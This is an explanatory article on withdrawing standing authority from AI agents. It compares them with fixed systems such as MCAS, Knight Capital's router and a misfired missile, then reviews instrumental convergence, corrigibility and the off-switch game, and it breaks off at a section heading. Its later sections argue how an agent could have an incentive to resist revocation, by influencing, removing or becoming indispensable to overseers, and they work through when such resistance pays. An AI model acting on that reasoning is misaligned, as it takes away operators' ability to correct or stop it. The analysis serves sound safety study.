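# Revoking standing authority from goal-directed AI agents and from fixed automatic systems

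## Standing authority and what it means to revoke it

Standing authority is permission, granted in advance, to take a class of actions without approval for each one. For example, a night nurse may be allowed to give paracetamol without phoning a doctor, and a ship's officer of the watch may be allowed to change course to avoid a collision while the captain sleeps. Organisations now give standing authority to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, sometimes for days, with little supervision. An agent's operator is the person or body entitled to grant and withdraw its authority. Revocation means withdrawing all or part of a standing authority, so that the withdrawn part no longer permits any action.

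For most of the history of machines, revoking authority needed little thought because someone could switch the machine off. Those machines were fixed automatic systems, which did not plan and responded to each input as their designers had decided in advance. A goal-directed agent chooses actions by how well they serve an outcome, and it changes its plan when something blocks it, which can include losing authority. This matters most in military use, where an agent may hold wide permissions and its operator may lose contact with it.

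### Authority and ability

Authority differs from the technical ability to act. A cleaner's master key opens the director's office, but the cleaner isn't allowed to read the papers on the desk. For software, Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates what an agent can do, what its access rights let it do, and what present conditions justify its doing. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent passes its evaluation under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality, which a severe market disruption then breaks. The agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials haven't changed, but letting it trade alone is no longer justified. Shajari would then reduce its authority to smaller positions, to trades that a human approves, or to recommendations only. Revocation can therefore be partial, and the agent need not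 have done anything wrong.

People often do less than their access rights allow. An employee with the ability and formal permission to make a payment may still hold back because something looks odd or because a mistake could end their career. Shajari argues that an operator cannot count on an agent to show this kind of restraint. The operator can decide in a second to withdraw the agent's authority, but the agent can still act until every system that accepted its credentials has stopped accepting them.

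### Why operators grant authority in advance

The alternative to standing authority is approval for each action. It is safer in an obvious way, and few institutions could run on it. *Toward a Science of Intent*, a 2026 paper on delegating to agents, starts from the observation that institutions already delegate by approving rules and leaving single actions to whoever applies them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes the same for AI, in the form of a "delegation envelope": the set of actions $a$, out of all those available, that pass four tests at once,

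$$D = \{\, a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a) \,\}.$$

The tests concern the meaning of the request ($\sigma$), the evidence for acting ($\epsilon$), the procedure ($\pi$) and the institution's rules ($\iota$). The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and escalates the matter or abstains outside it. Since software often has to estimate whether an action passes the tests, the proposal requires more confidence for more serious actions.

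How much standing authority an agent should have depends on the stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes default standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For health care or critical infrastructure, it proposes permissions that are granted just in time, cover only the current task and, where appropriate, require a human's approval. Armed forces have strong reasons, which predate AI, to grant standing authority on military networks, even though the stakes there seem comparable to those in health care and critical infrastructure.

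One is speed, which the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), a doctrine publication on delegating decisions, illustrates with an episode near the Bosnian town of Bihac. On 12 March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery opened fire on French troops of the UN force. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, and a gunship joined them later. But a strike needed approval from the UN Secretary-General's special representative, who spent several hours seeking a political solution. Many French soldiers were hurt in the meantime. Approval came at midnight on the 13th, but by then weather, communications problems and the difficulty of finding the targets again prevented the strike. The Air Force treats this as a clear case of holding authority too tightly. One could answer that weighing the politics was the representative's job, and that requiring approval for each action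 is slow because it gives someone time to do that.

The case for standing authority is stronger when communications are lost, since there may be nobody to ask. The Air Force expects dispersed units to lose contact with higher headquarters, so it wants commanders to settle who may do what before operations begin. The authorities they hand down may be "temporary, enduring, or conditions based". The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) adds that adversaries now deliberately target communications, and recommends spreading decision authority among subordinate commanders for that reason. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar case for autonomous weapons in the Indo-Pacific, where US forces may have to fight without reliable links. It argues that human judgment enters when someone authorises force before a weapon is deployed, and that even many existing weapons never had continuous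 oversight afterwards.

Volume is another reason to grant standing authority. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it waives that review for certain defensive systems that act against "time-critical or saturation attacks" under an operator's supervision. A saturation attack involves too many incoming threats for a person to approve shooting at each one. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, but people who defend networks describe much the same problem. DefenseScoop's *Are DOD’s rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* (2025) cites the growing scale and speed of cyber threats and reports Representative Don Bacon's complaint that the military's own rules were holding it back.

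These arguments were originally about people rather than machines. The Air Force bases delegation on trust that people build through shared experience, and it considers the approach poorly suited to nuclear operations and to certain offensive cyber and space operations. If a communications link is too poor to carry a request for approval, it is also too poor to carry an order to stop, so the conditions that make it sensible to grant authority in advance often make that authority hard to revoke.

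### What an AI agent is made of

An agent is built around a language model, which produces text, including requests to use tools. The model cannot access a network by itself. Surrounding software, often called the harness, reads those requests, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. The tools work because the agent holds credentials, which are keys, tokens or certificates that let their holder use a system. Many agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job.

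Sub-agents make it harder to determine who may do what. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, an agent can discover other agents while it runs and act on authority inherited from a user or another agent. A system that receives a request therefore has to check both who is asking and on whose behalf. Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent should pass on only the authority that the sub-task needs. Even then, the sub-agent also holds authority, so an operator who stops the first agent has not necessarily stopped the sub-agent.

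### Five meanings of "switching off"

People say that they have switched an agent off when they have done any of five rather different things.

Stopping a process, as when someone force-quits a frozen browser, shows only that the program is no longer running on that machine. Even this takes care with agents. *Airlock* (2026), which surveys the controls in common agent frameworks, found that killing a process is the only way to force a stop. The other ways of stopping work under way mostly rely on the software concerned to carry out the stop. CrewAI, one of those frameworks, had no stop command, only limits on time and on the number of steps. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says a full stop should prevent new tool starts and new requests to the model, close open requests for approval, and stop helper agents. Timing is the hard part. If the harness checks for a stop order once per step,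 a tool can start between checks. Checking before every tool start and every new request closes that gap but requires more checks.

Permission can be withdrawn without stopping whoever holds it. When a bank blocks a lost card, someone who finds it can still try to pay with it, but the payment fails. On the internet, permission usually takes the form of an access token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a program may use an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program requests that the issuing server invalidate a token. Invalidation is immediate in principle, but the change may reach some servers later than others. Some tokens also contain proof of their own validity, so a service can accept them without consulting the issuer. Revoking these immediately requires an extra channel between issuer and service, which the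 standard leaves undefined. Withdrawing permission is attractive because it is precise. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls for a user to be able to end an agent's authority while keeping the account it worked on.

Permission can also expire. A visitor's badge, for example, may stop opening doors at six o'clock. Authority that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it is a lease, and Lodderstedt and colleagues mention short-lived tokens as an alternative to immediate revocation. A lease ends without a message having to reach anybody, which is a great advantage where communications are bad. But the operator has to wait for it to lapse, so a misbehaving agent with a one-hour token could keep its authority for up to an hour.

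Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a draft extension to a standard way of connecting models to tools, the server doing the work must acknowledge a cancellation but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". A task may still run to completion after the acknowledgement, so the acknowledgement is weak evidence that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, think this design is necessary because a remote job may already have passed a point of no return.

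Withdrawing permission also doesn't necessarily cancel actions already requested. Shajari describes an order that a trading agent places in a queue while its authority is at version 41. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which moves the authority to version 42. If the program that empties the queue treats every item as already approved, it submits the old order anyway. The remedy is to check the version again at the moment of submission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar check in its list for reviewers: whether revoking a task stops pending and in-flight calls as well as later ones.

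The last meaning is undoing effects, as when someone restores a deleted file from a backup. None of the other four does this. How much can be undone depends on the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and count a financial trade or a deleted database as irreversible. Recovery tools in agent frameworks also do less than their names suggest. According to *Airlock*, they mostly return to a saved state or replay the work from there, which runs later steps again and does not contain effects already on their way to other systems.

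An operator who revokes authority usually wants quiescence, the state in which no further effect can occur under that authority. Zhu and Wang show that a dead process, a revoked token and an acknowledged cancellation together don't guarantee quiescence, because a message already in another system's queue can take effect later.

### An invented example: the air base

In this invented case, an AI agent defends the computer network of an air base. Its operator, the officer in charge of network defence, has given it standing authority for 72 hours to block traffic and to isolate machines (cut them off from the rest of the network). The officer expects intrusions to spread faster than anyone could approve each response, and thinks the base may lose contact with higher headquarters. A fixed rule runs alongside the agent and blocks any address after ten failed logins. Before the 72 hours are up,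 the officer decides to revoke the authority of both.

| What the officer does | The fixed rule | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the process | No new blocks | Model and harness halt; sub-agents on other machines may carry on |
| Withdraws permission | The firewall refuses changes from the rule | The firewall refuses the agent's credential; any credentials that sub-agents hold need the same treatment |
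| Lets permission expire | Nothing happens, unless the rule has an end date | Authority ends at hour 72 and no sooner |
| Cancels work in progress | Almost nothing to cancel, since a block takes effect at once | An order to isolate twenty machines may be half done |
| Undoes effects | Someone deletes addresses from a list | Someone reconnects machines, after checking which ones an intruder has reached |

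Most of the extra trouble in the right-hand column comes from the agent's having more parts and longer jobs, and an ordinary program with as many helpers and queues would cause much of it too. But even an agent with few parts would differ from the rule, because it can learn that it is about to lose its authority, either by reading a message or by inferring it from a refused command. The rule counts failed logins and receives no such information. The agent is also assigned to keep intruders out, which it will do less well without the power to isolate machines.

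Does the agent have a reason to resist, because keeping its authority would serve its goal, or perhaps only a tendency to resist from training? If it did resist, would the officer's revocation still work?

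## Fixed automatic systems and the assumptions behind the off switch

The air base's fixed rule stops when the officer stops it because its designers decided in advance what would happen then. A bench drill is simpler. Pressing its red button opens a contact, which cuts the current to the motor, and the drill slows down. The drill has no information about the button until someone presses it, so it turns the same way a second before the press as it did an hour earlier.

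Larger machines often have a controller that runs a shutdown sequence when it receives the stop signal. Engineers write that sequence and can test it many times in the factory before anyone's safety depends on it. Unlike a switch that cuts the power, which works whatever the controller is doing, a switch that sends a signal relies on the controller to stop the machine. It is reasonable to rely on the controller as long as it always responds to the signal in the same way.

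### Emergency stops on factory machines

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts at once. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* gives the example of pulling out the plug and waiting. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked to rest, then removes it. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* also lists category 2, in which the machine comes to rest under control and the power stays on.

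Many machines need power to stop well, even in an emergency. The motors that swing a robot arm can also brake it. In the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the section *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a category 1 stop in which the motors slow the robot for about a second before the power goes off. Without power, a heavy arm may travel further before it stops. A magnetic chuck grips a workpiece by magnetism, and if it lets go while the work is spinning, the work flies off. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the second edition of the standard ISO 13850 on emergency stops, notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running through the stop.

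ISO allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, and a risk assessment of the machine determines which. The stop must always be available and override every other function. It must stay in effect until someone resets it by hand where it was activated. Resetting it may allow a restart but must not trigger it. ISO also requires that a worker be able to press the button without first considering the effects. This requirement is demanding because the designers must already have found a safe way to stop the machine from any state it is likely to be in.

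An emergency stop must also be available whenever someone needs it. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) rejects a hinged yellow flap, found on some small bench drills, with a red button that pushes the real stop button underneath. The flap is unreliable because someone can leave it open. ISO raises a similar concern about portable control units, since a worker may grab one that somebody has unplugged.

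Even a good emergency stop is only a backup to guards and other protection, and the standard excludes machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. Other rules cover aircraft, share-trading software and missiles, but the same ideas help explain three cases in which switching something off achieved much less than people needed.

### MCAS: a stop that reset itself

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft. MCAS acted without any command from the pilots. It activated when they were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high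 angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The original design required a high reading from only one sensor.

That sensor gave false readings on two flights. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The pilots could stop MCAS with trim switches on the control wheel, which interrupted or reversed the stabilizer's movement, or with a pair of cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor.

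The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that when a pilot released the trim switches, MCAS reset and then moved the stabilizer again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the NTSB, the US accident investigators, describes the result in the last phase of the Lion Air flight, when the stabilizer automatically moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only in part.

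Partial corrections mattered because MCAS moved the stabilizer by a set amount from wherever it already was. At low speeds that amount could reach 2.5 degrees. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second this takes a little over nine seconds, which fits the nine- and ten-second movements on the flight recorders. Suppose that each command is the full 2.5 degrees and that the pilots' $i$-th correction takes back $u_i$ degrees. After $n$ rounds the stabilizer has moved nose-down by

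$$s_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (2.5 - u_i)$$

degrees from where it started. A crew that took back 2 degrees each time would be 5 degrees out after ten rounds. So the limit on each command did not limit the total, and the FAA found that repeated commands could put the aircraft so far out of trim that pulling on the control column could not correct it. On a factory machine, ISO's rule that a reset must never cause a restart would have excluded this behaviour. The trim switch wasn't an emergency stop, of course, but it was what the pilots' thumbs were on.

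The cutout switches did stop MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew, the captain used them, switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could cope using existing procedures. In November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure that included the cutout.

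Four months later the Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches too. But by then the aircraft was out of trim, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. They still had a hand wheel, which had been enough for the earlier Lion Air crew, but it was a poor substitute for the motor when the aircraft was this hard to hold level. The cutout was much like a category 0 stop on a machine that needed power to reach a safe position. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, which suggests that the cutout was no longer on. MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

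MCAS moved the stabilizer after each release because Boeing had written that rule, not because it aimed to defeat the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, along with a lack of transparency by its managers and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing's repair fits that diagnosis and did not require changing the purpose of MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control through the column.

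Boeing had tested the original design for unintended activation by moving the stabilizer in a simulator at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command and watching how pilots responded. It did not simulate the false sensor reading behind such a command, so the test pilots did not also face the shaking control column and the warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the accident crews faced. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act at once. The NTSB found that the crews on all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

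During development, Boeing extended MCAS from high-speed turns to low-speed flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the US, describes MCAS as going from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" as a result. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment after a 2016 change and left the hazard rating unchanged, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

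### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop procedure

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

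The program, a router called SMARS, took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until the customer's order was filled. An old function on the same servers, Power Peg, had once done this, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

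When customers' orders arrived with that flag on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but this information did not reach SMARS.

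Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

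Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. So its technologists looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The trouble had started with the new code, and in one attempt at a repair they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working. But those servers also held the old Power Peg code, and new orders now activated it there as well.

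When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Switching the system off at 9:31 would have saved Knight a great deal of money, but doing so at the end of the 45 minutes could not close the positions. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

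The router kept sending orders because Knight had disconnected the only mechanism for stopping Power Peg. It was not pursuing profit or any other goal. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

### A munition after launch

An artillery shell has no off switch once fired, though its crew can decide not to fire the next one. Rules on deactivating weapons help only where something can still receive the order. Some guided missiles can take commands in flight, but the flight can be too fast for people to give those commands in time.

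Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at two US Navy jets that its crew had mistaken for enemy anti-ship missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation. Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26, and someone radioed "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement or cease fire. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy also found that people had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire.

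The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second crew used their afterburners, watched the other missile's motor burn out, and felt their jet shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Neither account shows whether the cruiser could still have diverted or destroyed the missiles in flight. After 11:26, an order to stop firing could at most have protected a third jet, which the cruiser had targeted but did not fire on.

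The Navy's investigators blamed the mistake on people and equipment. The system for identifying friendly aircraft kept failing, the data link between ships and jets was unreliable, and the Gettysburg had trained little with the carrier group. The investigators judged the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The missiles worked as designed. A homing missile arguably pursues an outcome, since it corrects its course towards a target, but it steers by a fixed rule and would fly the same course whether or not someone on the ship was about to call a ceasefire.

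### The five assumptions

People who rely on an off switch usually assume the following, mostly without stating it:

1. **The system does not change its behaviour because a stop is coming.** It acts the same way whether the operator is about to press the switch or has gone home.
2. **All its authority runs through the switch.** There is no second server, battery or control path that the switch leaves working.
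3. **Its reach is fixed at installation.** What it can affect today is what its installers approved.
4. **Nothing it started continues after it stops.** Once the system is off, no further effects follow from what it did earlier.
5. **Its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.** A stop that worked in the factory or the simulator will work in service.

The three cases break four of these without any goal-directed agent.

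| Assumption | MCAS | Knight Capital | Munition without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No change because a stop is coming | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 2. All authority runs through the switch | Holds for the cutout switches; fails for the trim switches | Fails: removing code from seven servers left Power Peg able to trade | Fails: no switch reaches it after launch |
| 3. Reach fixed at installation | Holds, but the reach was greater than a limit on each command suggested | Fails: staff changed the code and reused an old flag | Holds |
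| 4. Nothing continues after the stop | Fails: the aircraft stayed out of trim | Fails: billions of dollars in positions remained | Fails: a ceasefire leaves it in flight |
| 5. Tests predict use | Fails: the simulator tests left out the sensor fault | Fails: nobody retested Power Peg after 2005 | Not at issue |

Some of these entries are debatable. Knight arguably breaks assumption 3 only on a technicality, because Knight's staff, not the router itself, accidentally extended the router's reach. That matters for blame, but an operator who thinks a system can do only what it could do when it was installed is wrong either way. The munition could also go under assumption 4 alone, if we treat the ship as the system and the shell as something it started. Under either description, the order to stop arrives too late.

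Assumption 4 fails in all three cases, and a better switch would not have changed that. Stopping sooner would have reduced the damage, but someone would still have had to trim the aircraft or sell the shares. Software can leave similar problems behind after it stops, such as orders in queues and credentials that still work.

Assumption 1 holds in every case. MCAS comes closest to breaking it, because it responded to the pilots' attempts to stop it. But it responded to a switch that a pilot had already released, and would have behaved the same way whether or not the captain was about to reach for the cutout.

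Assumption 1 supports the others. Engineers can repair failures of assumptions 2 to 5 one at a time, and the repairs last because a fixed system does not respond to being repaired. When Boeing limited what MCAS could do, MCAS did not start moving the stabilizer in another way. If Knight had connected its account limit to the router, the router would not have started trading through a different account. Assumption 1 can fail only if a system has information that a stop is coming and that information can change what the system does. An AI agent that reads its operator's messages may already have that information.

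## The argument that a goal gives an agent reason to keep its authority

The oldest argument that AI agents will break assumption 1, and change their behaviour because a stop is coming, is about goals. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays on and keeps its permissions, so it has a reason to interfere when someone tries to take them away, even if it doesn't fear being switched off. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others made this argument years before anyone could test it on a capable agent. How much it proves depends a good deal on what "goal" and "reason" mean.

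### What counts as goal-directed

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. In one of its examples, a mouse is in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, the mouse starts going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

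A thermostat fails this test, even though it seems to aim at a temperature. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. MCAS by itself also fails, because if someone had reversed the stabilizer's controls, MCAS would have followed the same rule and pushed the nose up.

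A chess program that searches many moves ahead passes the test. If someone changes a rule of the game and updates the program's model of the rules, the program plays differently because different moves now win.

A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its model usually stays the same after training, and Kenton and colleagues hold that a fixed policy produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) generally isn't an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. But if a competent language-model agent reads that the command for isolating a machine now wipes the machine's disk, it will look for another command. So a language-model agent is goal-directed to the extent that it adapts to such information, and this probably varies between models and between tasks.

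### What counts as an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition of the kind of incentive that matters here. They draw a decision as a diagram, with arrows for causal influence running from the agent's decision $D$ to its utility $U$, a number for how well it achieves its goal. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on some variable $X$ in between if, for every optimal policy,

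$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

given what the agent observes. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would give it, while $d$ had no other effect. Put simply, the agent's influence on $X$ makes a difference to its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a chain of arrows from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

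In the invented air base example, $X$ is whether the officer revokes the agent's authority. An arrow runs from $D$ to $X$ because the agent can send the officer messages, and another runs from $X$ to $U$ because the agent does its job worse without the power to isolate machines.

The chess program's diagram has no arrow from $D$ to $X$, because its only actions are chess moves and no move affects the laptop's lid. Closing the laptop mid-game would prevent the program from winning, so in the terms of Everitt and colleagues, control over the lid would have value, but there is no incentive to control it. An earlier paper on the same method, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains that this distinction is useful because incentives should help to predict behaviour, and so should cover only what the agent can influence. Omohundro must have had in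 mind a robot that could do more than move pieces when he gave his best-known example, a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care.

The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. Kenton and colleagues also found that one diagram can support opposite conclusions. For example, a system might recommend articles and earn reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. The diagram appears to show no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers trained that model on users whose opinions the recommendations had already shifted, the system's policy does depend on how opinions shift.

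In this sense, whether an agent has an incentive depends on its goal and its situation. An agent may have an incentive to keep its authority and not act on it, because it plans badly or because something else matters more. It may also resist revocation without such an incentive, because of a tendency it acquired in training.

### The argument in four premises

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that goal-driven systems will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) made the claim more carefully, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as self-preservation and resources because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. This is called the instrumental convergence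 thesis because agents with different goals converge on these things as means to their goals.

Nate Soares and colleagues applied the idea to correction and shutdown in *Corrigibility* (2015). They listed what a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, would have to do. It would tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and would not manipulate or deceive them. It would also tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it developed. The instrumental convergence thesis gives reason to doubt that an agent would do these things by default.

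For standing authority, the argument comes to this:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Having the authority makes the agent more likely to achieve the goal.
3. The agent can foresee that its operator may revoke the authority, and can do something to make revocation less likely or less effective.
4. Doing so would cost the goal less than it would gain.

If all four premises hold, the agent has an incentive to resist revocation. Premises 1 and 2 come from Omohundro and Bostrom. Premises 3 and 4 describe the situation the agent must be in for the argument to apply.

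An agent can resist revocation without defying anyone. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats the possibility of revocation as a discount on the value of any goal that the agent regards as settled, and lists ways to reduce that discount: removing the people who can revoke, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them, or influencing them. The argument does not determine which of these the agent would choose, because that depends on what each would require of the agent. If an operator revokes authority only after misbehaviour, the least demanding way to keep it may be to behave well.

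An agent with a harmless goal can still have an incentive to keep its authority. As Clark points out, an agent that aims at human welfare has a strong reason not to kill or injure anyone, but it could make an override less likely without hurting people much. The few people who can override the agent are a small part of the population whose welfare it counts.

### What resistance is worth

Suppose that the air base agent has a 0.9 chance of keeping intruders out if it keeps its authority to isolate machines and a 0.3 chance if it loses it. There is a 20% chance that the officer revokes the authority. If the agent does nothing about this, its chance of success is

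$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

If the agent could guarantee that it would keep its authority, its chance of completing the mission would be 0.9. Resistance that is sure to succeed therefore adds 0.12 to that chance, and is worthwhile only if it harms the mission by less than that in other ways. In general, the gain is the probability of revocation times the difference that the authority makes to the chance of completing the mission, here 0.2 × 0.6.

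Once the officer has decided to revoke its authority, an agent that learns of the decision has a 0.3 chance of success instead of 0.9. Resisting could then raise its chance by up to 0.6, five times the earlier gain.

The incentive also depends on what happens when an attempt to keep the authority fails. Suppose the officer then ends the mission, so the chance of success drops to zero. An attempt that works with probability $k$ gives the agent a $0.9k$ chance of success. Before the officer decides whether to revoke, the agent has a 0.78 chance without an attempt, so trying helps only if $k$ is above about 0.87. Once the officer has decided to revoke, that chance is only 0.3, so trying helps if $k$ is above one third. The incentive is therefore strongest when the agent knows revocation is coming and is unlikely to succeed without the authority. The officer could weaken it by giving less notice,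 or by making sure that the agent can still do a reasonable job without the authority.

All of this assumes that the agent's only goal is the mission. If the agent also values obeying the officer, disobedience brings a further loss, and a loss equivalent to more than 0.12 would outweigh the gain in the original case.

### The off-switch game

A goal can sometimes give an agent a reason to let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes the best-known example. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means waiting while a human decides whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether this action is good, which the human knows.

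Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a perfect overseer, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. More generally, if $u$ is the unknown value of the action,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0).$$

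The left side is the value of deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision carries information about the robot's goal.

That advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and also if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. In the original case, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, so it beats switching off only while $e$ is below about 43%. The table gives the same calculation for a more confident robot.

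| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect overseer | Deferring is best if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Never strictly best |

If an overseer is wrong one time in twenty, a robot that is 99% sure would go ahead without asking. This may even be the better choice if its confidence is justified. But the robot makes the same calculation when its confidence is mistaken, which is when people most need the switch. Delay can also remove the robot's reason to defer. At 99%, the advantage of deferring is only 0.2, so it would disappear if waiting lowered the payoff by more than that, as could easily happen on a military network with poor links.

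*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of stop orders in law and engineering, quotes Russell's conclusion in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves to be switched off". Clark accepts that uncertainty reverses the incentive to keep authority if the agent judges its own uncertainty accurately and the human chooses sensibly. The effect depends on whether the agent treats revocation as evidence that it was about to do the wrong thing. An agent whose only goal is to keep intruders out, and which is certain that the officer wants this, learns nothing from the officer's decision and does not benefit from deferring.

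### What Turner and colleagues prove

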